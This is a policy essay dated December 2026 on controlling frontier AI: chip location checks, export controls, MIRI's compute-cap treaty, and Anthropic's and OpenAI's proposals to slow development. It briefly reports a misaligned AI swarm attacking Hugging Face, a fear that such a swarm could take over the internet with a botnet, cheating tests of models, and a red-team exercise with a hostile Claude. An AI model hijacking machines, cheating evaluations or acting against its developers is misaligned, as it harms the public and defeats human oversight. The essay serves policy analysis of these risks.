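Nvidia is starting to require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. Congress may soon make such checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. One of those two is the AI Overwatch Act, under which Chinese buyers could never purchase the most advanced chips or use them remotely. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

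A server at a known location can use the speed of light to check how far away a chip could be. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, but a chip that never replies quickly to a server near its registered address should be inspected.

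*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, points out weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead of location checks, and the text doesn't require the audits to be unannounced, so a smuggler could have the chips in place on the day of an audit. The department would also have up to a year to impose the first requirements. Both points seem fair, although the final text may differ.

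Location checks would make large-scale chip smuggling harder, but they would do little about someone who rents an H100 in Ohio, because the chip would be in a permitted location.

### China's draft rules on AI exports

China published a draft of its own export controls on 16 October 2026. It lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but they could let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface without permission. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

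The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and gives new open-source exports a simpler licensing procedure. Even the simpler procedure could matter a great deal because Chinese companies make most of the best open models. If officials had to approve each release, they could stop a dangerous model before anyone downloaded it. None of the American or European measures gives a government that power over the weights of Chinese models.

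The Chinese government may not want to use it that way. President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while calling for human control over AI. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted by The Next Web, says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. The controls are also not yet final. ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that until they are, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

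The United States has dropped its only export control on model weights. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that officials never enforced and that the November rule formally repealed. It would not have affected small groups much, because it covered only closed weights, not published ones.

### Treating chips like uranium

The deterrence plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* is for rival states. For terrorists and weak states, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, modelled on how governments keep nuclear, chemical and biological materials away from them. Governments would track every high-end AI chip, license sales and require owners to report resales. Chips could carry features that shut them down if someone moved them without permission. Developers would guard their weights against theft and check the identity of customers who wanted help with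 dangerous subjects such as virology. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against publishing weights that could help people cause mass casualties.

The comparison with uranium works fairly well for large fleets of chips, because few companies can make advanced chips and a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide. It works less well for small numbers of chips, since eight H100s are enough to run a capable agent, while a few grams of enriched uranium aren't enough to build a bomb. If governments lost track of 1% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, the missing chips would fill about 25,000 eight-chip servers.

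Model weights are even less like uranium, since copying them costs almost nothing. If another developer soon publishes an equally good model, guarding a closed one only delays small groups.

### Lines low enough to stop small actors

Some researchers want to halt the development of more capable AI everywhere. An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have committed states not to develop AI above a "Moratorium Threshold" and to regulate it above a lower "Danger Threshold".

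The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, has since drafted a more detailed agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. People could keep using existing AI applications, but nobody could train much better models until it was safe.

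The agreement proposed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would have inspectors monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (the later stages that refine an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. The coalition would also track any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or two typical servers.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training, because an owner below the chip limit could break the training ban only very slowly. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need 18 days to do 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24. That threshold is a tenth of the European one and a hundredth of the American ones. Epoch AI estimates that to train Kimi K2.5, Moonshot used almost six times as much compute as the ban would allow.

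Limits this low would stop anyone from legally training another model like Kimi K2.5, so small groups would have no better open models to download. But they could keep the ones they already had and improve them a little. Teaching Llama to reason would have taken about 1/4,000 of the compute allowed under the ban on post-training, and 1/400 of the level at which monitoring starts.

The limits would also weaken as research continued. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a 10^24 run would achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^26 today. At tenfold a year, this would take two years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Much of that research looks like ordinary computer science. If a student publishes a way to train a small model with a tenth of the data, anyone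 can use it, including people with hidden clusters, who could then train more dangerous models.

Stopping small actors takes much more intrusive rules than supervising large ones. A government can supervise a few large companies by inspecting them, but to stop anyone with two servers it has to know who owns small clusters, what those owners are training and which ideas researchers are spreading.

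A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought someone might be able to build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. A ban at that level would be very hard to enforce, so the commenter argued that any plan should avoid depending on one. Nobody knows whether so little compute could be enough, and it is far less than developers have used for any leading model. If it is enough, compute limits will eventually fail, though they could still provide time to prepare.

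### Objections to controlling access

A halt would require large sacrifices. The ban would reach well beyond the largest companies, because a training run at 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold for banning all training, costs about $2.7 million in rented chips. People would also give up whatever better models could do for medicine, science and computer security. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. Whether people find their case convincing depends on how likely they think extinction is, since someone who puts it at one in three would accept these losses but someone who puts it at one in a thousand probably wouldn't.

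Another objection is that inspectors would end up watching private people. MIRI chose its limits to leave out most household and personal use, and says that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. The limit of 16 H100s therefore equals about 50 to 160 home computers today. If home computers doubled in speed every two years, a single one would reach the limit in 11 to 15 years. Governments would then have to either register computers in people's homes or raise the limit, even though hidden training would by then need less compute than ever. Registration would still be far milder than Bostrom's idea of recording everyone all the time, since inspectors would track hardware rather than people. The ban on research is harder to enforce without reading what people write.

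The third worry is that controls concentrate power. Whoever decides which clusters may run, and for what, could favour allies or exempt a secret project of their own. A general or head of state planning a coup would benefit from having the only large fleet of chips. Halting the leading developers as well would reduce this danger, because nobody would be allowed to pull further ahead, but some danger would remain because the states enforcing the halt would keep their existing models and chips.

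The White House review has already caused a small dispute of this kind. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that the big companies have read the rules while open-source developers mostly haven't, and a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish them. According to The Standard, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made the opposite complaint, that a voluntary review of closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Publishing the rules would answer the first complaint and part of the second.

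These objections apply much less to the laws already passed. Requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework doesn't invade anyone's privacy, and small competitors fall below the thresholds. The objections are strongest against measures that would reach small groups, such as identity checks on every rented server or limits on what researchers may publish. Checks on chip rentals seem the easiest of these to justify, because banks already verify their customers, and sellers of compute could do the same without learning what honest customers are working on.

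### Which routes each measure covers

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Inside a company | Inside a government project | A small group | An AI on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (10^25 FLOP) | In force | Yes, for models on the EU market | Not if military or for national security | No | No |
| California's SB 53 (10^26 FLOP) | In force | Yes | No | No | Only through its developer's reports |
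| New York's RAISE Act (10^26 FLOP) | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | No | Only through its developer's reports |
| FRONTIER Act (10^26 FLOP) | Not passed | Yes | No | No | Only through its developer's reports |
| White House review | Voluntary, finalised in August | Closed models, if the company agrees | No | No | No |
| US chip export and rental controls | In force, with wider rental rules since November | Mainly Chinese companies | Rival states | Rarely, as most need too few chips | No |
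| Chip Security Act | Agreed for the defence bill, not passed | Companies using smuggled chips | States using smuggled chips | Only if its chips are smuggled | No |
| China's export controls | Draft, with advance registration | Chinese companies sending models abroad | No | Possibly, by blocking new open models | No |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Proposal only | Yes | Yes, if states allow inspections | New training, but not existing open models | Large fleets, but not a few hidden copies |

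## If the large developers slow down, does the risk pass to smaller ones?

No law yet limits how quickly a company may improve its AI models. In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits of their own, and Anthropic delayed its next large training run. The usual objection is that when careful companies slow down, less careful ones catch up. Whether that happens depends on how much the less careful companies rely on the careful ones' work.

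### What Anthropic proposed

Dario Amodei changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons, which he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that, since the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

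Amodei wants companies to "pace" their progress, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling strong ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. He also proposes that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that their governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

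The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, sets out principles for a federal law. One is that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. It has also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

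Outsiders can't confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when its safeguards are good enough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint, but also points out that Anthropic had told investors in its October share prospectus about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble, so the delay is probably real.

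### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on capability instead of a waiting period. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that developers agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity until they can understand and monitor their models better.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p_i to the token that actually came next at each of N positions, then

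perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Sam Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other tests. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

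Perplexity also has a serious weakness as a safety limit, because a company could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone might even encourage this, so the other tests would have to detect such gains.

A shared limit would also affect followers differently from a delay. Developers below the limit could keep improving until they reached it, so if it stayed fixed for longer than their lag behind the leaders, the leaders would lose their advantage in whatever it restricts. This would be safe only if the followers stopped at the limit too.

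### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Critics of a pause were already raising the objection about followers in 2023. As Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes it, the companies most concerned about safety would be the most likely to obey a pause, and would lose ground to the others for no gain. Critics also expected chips to keep improving during a pause, so that capabilities would jump when it ended. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world would have about 12% more compute after six weeks and 60% more after six months. The jump would therefore be a minor worry for Anthropic's delay but a more serious one for a long delay.

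The companies face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but each gains customers and investors by continuing, whatever the others do. OpenAI said in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

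### How much of the lead would a halt use up?

Suppose that the leaders are L months ahead and stop making progress for h months. Let d be the share of the followers' progress that depends on new work by the leaders. The remaining lead is roughly

L − h × (1 − d)

If the leaders were four months ahead and halted for six weeks (1.4 months), followers who advanced independently would cut the lead to about two and a half months. If half of the followers' progress depended on the leaders, the lead would still be more than three months. The table also shows a seven-month lead and a much longer halt.

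| Lead before | Halt | Lead after, if followers are independent | If half their progress depends on the leaders | If all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 weeks | 2.6 months | 3.3 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | Followers are 2 months ahead | 1 month | 4 months |
| 7 months | 6 weeks | 5.6 months | 6.3 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |

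The last column is too favourable to the leaders. Followers could keep learning for a while from models the leaders had already released, so even followers that depended completely on the leaders would close some of the gap before they stalled.

The best evidence on Chinese developers is in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which estimates that they are six or seven months behind American developers and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The estimate is partly based on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. Taken literally, this means that Chinese developers would need about a year to reach today's frontier on their own. They would probably need less,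 because they would keep what they have already learned.

The same figures suggest that American companies could give up a lot of compute without losing their lead. If a 16-fold advantage gives them a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Halving American companies' compute would therefore shorten their lead by about three months, or less if Chinese developers also had less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

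Delaying releases would shrink the companies' lead even less, since Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to copy. But the companies would still be using those models internally, and a rogue deployment could begin there. Delaying release would not help prevent one unless the companies also restricted their own use.

### Six weeks without a training run

All of these calculations assume that the leaders' progress stops completely, but Anthropic has stopped much less than that. Its staff can still test new methods on smaller models, improve existing ones and prepare a better training run for January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note that this research will make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it.

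The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Anthropic will make up nearly all of the six-week training delay. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks, although the group suspects this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If followers gained those two or three days on Anthropic, a four-month lead would hardly change.

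Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model and slow the use of AI to improve AI. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

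Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model, so their results aren't independent confirmation. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They note that these delays are far short of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

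A delay of 126 days, just over four months, could still be enough for the leaders to lose their lead. Followers who were four months behind would catch up if they ignored the waiting period and their progress didn't depend on the leaders'. A weaker measure would reduce that loss, but it would also gain everyone less time.

### Who would catch up?

The companies closest behind Anthropic are its American rivals. Mathur writes that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic at the frontier. If Anthropic pauses alone, its rivals keep building more capable models, and Chinese developers can copy those instead.

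Large developers do not always slow down together. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that Meta was speeding up in August while OpenAI was holding back its largest training run. Meta and SpaceXAI both have very large numbers of chips, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 was among the worst models in Gray Swan's cheating tests. If either company took the lead, a well-resourced company would still be running the most dangerous models, perhaps with weaker precautions.

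Well-funded Chinese developers come next. They have far less compute than the American leaders, but enough to run agents on a scale no small group could match. So the objection is mainly about risk passing from some large developers to others.

An American slowdown wouldn't directly give small groups better models. They are the last to get them and would still have to wait for somebody to publish one. If Chinese developers depend on American work, the slowdown would delay them too, and small groups would get each new capability later. A limit on research compute might leave more chips for rent, which would let small groups run more copies of the models they already have, without making those models more capable.

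The exception would be a halt long enough for a developer of open-weight models to take the lead. If Moonshot or Z.ai had the world's best model and published its weights, a small group could download it the same day, and defenders would have no better model to prepare with. By the table's figures, independent followers are seven months behind, so the halt would have to last longer than that, and nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI has proposed such a long one.

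### What could people do with the extra time?

A slowdown helps inside a large company even if every follower keeps going, because staff have longer to improve monitoring before they give important work to a more capable model. According to Mathur, Anthropic has used some of its time to build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the summer's pauses that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls, and that they needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of one-off decisions.

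With small groups, a halt gives defenders more time only if it also delays the attackers. If open models advance independently of the leading developers, a halt at the frontier gives defenders less warning. Anthropic would discover a new kind of attack six weeks later than it would have without the halt, but criminals could use it just as early. If open models depend on the leaders, a halt delays the criminals too.

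A few extra weeks would also do little for neglected software. At their pace between June and early November, open-source maintainers would fix only about 150 of the thousands of reported flaws still waiting in six more weeks. An extra year would make a real difference, especially if AI did more of the repairs.

People who favour slowing down disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks safety work will take many years, longer than any American lead, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The disagreement is mostly about how hard the safety problem is, but it also determines how much the trailing developers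 matter, because a slowdown of a few months can rely on the existing lead, while one of several years needs China's agreement.

Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend that the government prepare now for a slowdown it may need later. This seems sensible while the size of the lead is uncertain, because it would take time to put inspectors and ways to measure research compute in place, and both would be useful even without a halt.

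### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful evidence would be how Chinese developers perform when they can copy less. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early finding that this and other measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If the next Chinese models fall further behind on private tests, their developers probably depend heavily on American work, and the leaders would lose little of their lead by slowing down. If the Chinese models keep pace, the objection to a slowdown becomes much stronger. The result will be hard to interpret, though, because new American rules on renting chips took effect in November and could also slow Chinese developers.

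If other American companies such as Meta, Google and SpaceXAI adopt waiting periods of their own, or a law requires them to, a careful company loses much less by slowing down. If they instead use Anthropic's delay to overtake it, companies will find it difficult to slow down voluntarily again.

Evaluators could also measure whether companies use a delay well. METR could repeat the exercise in which its researcher played a hostile Claude inside Anthropic, once before the delay and once after. If the model and the amount of effort stayed the same, the results would show whether the new safeguards worked. The evaluators would need good access, and thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not yet given them everything an employee can see.
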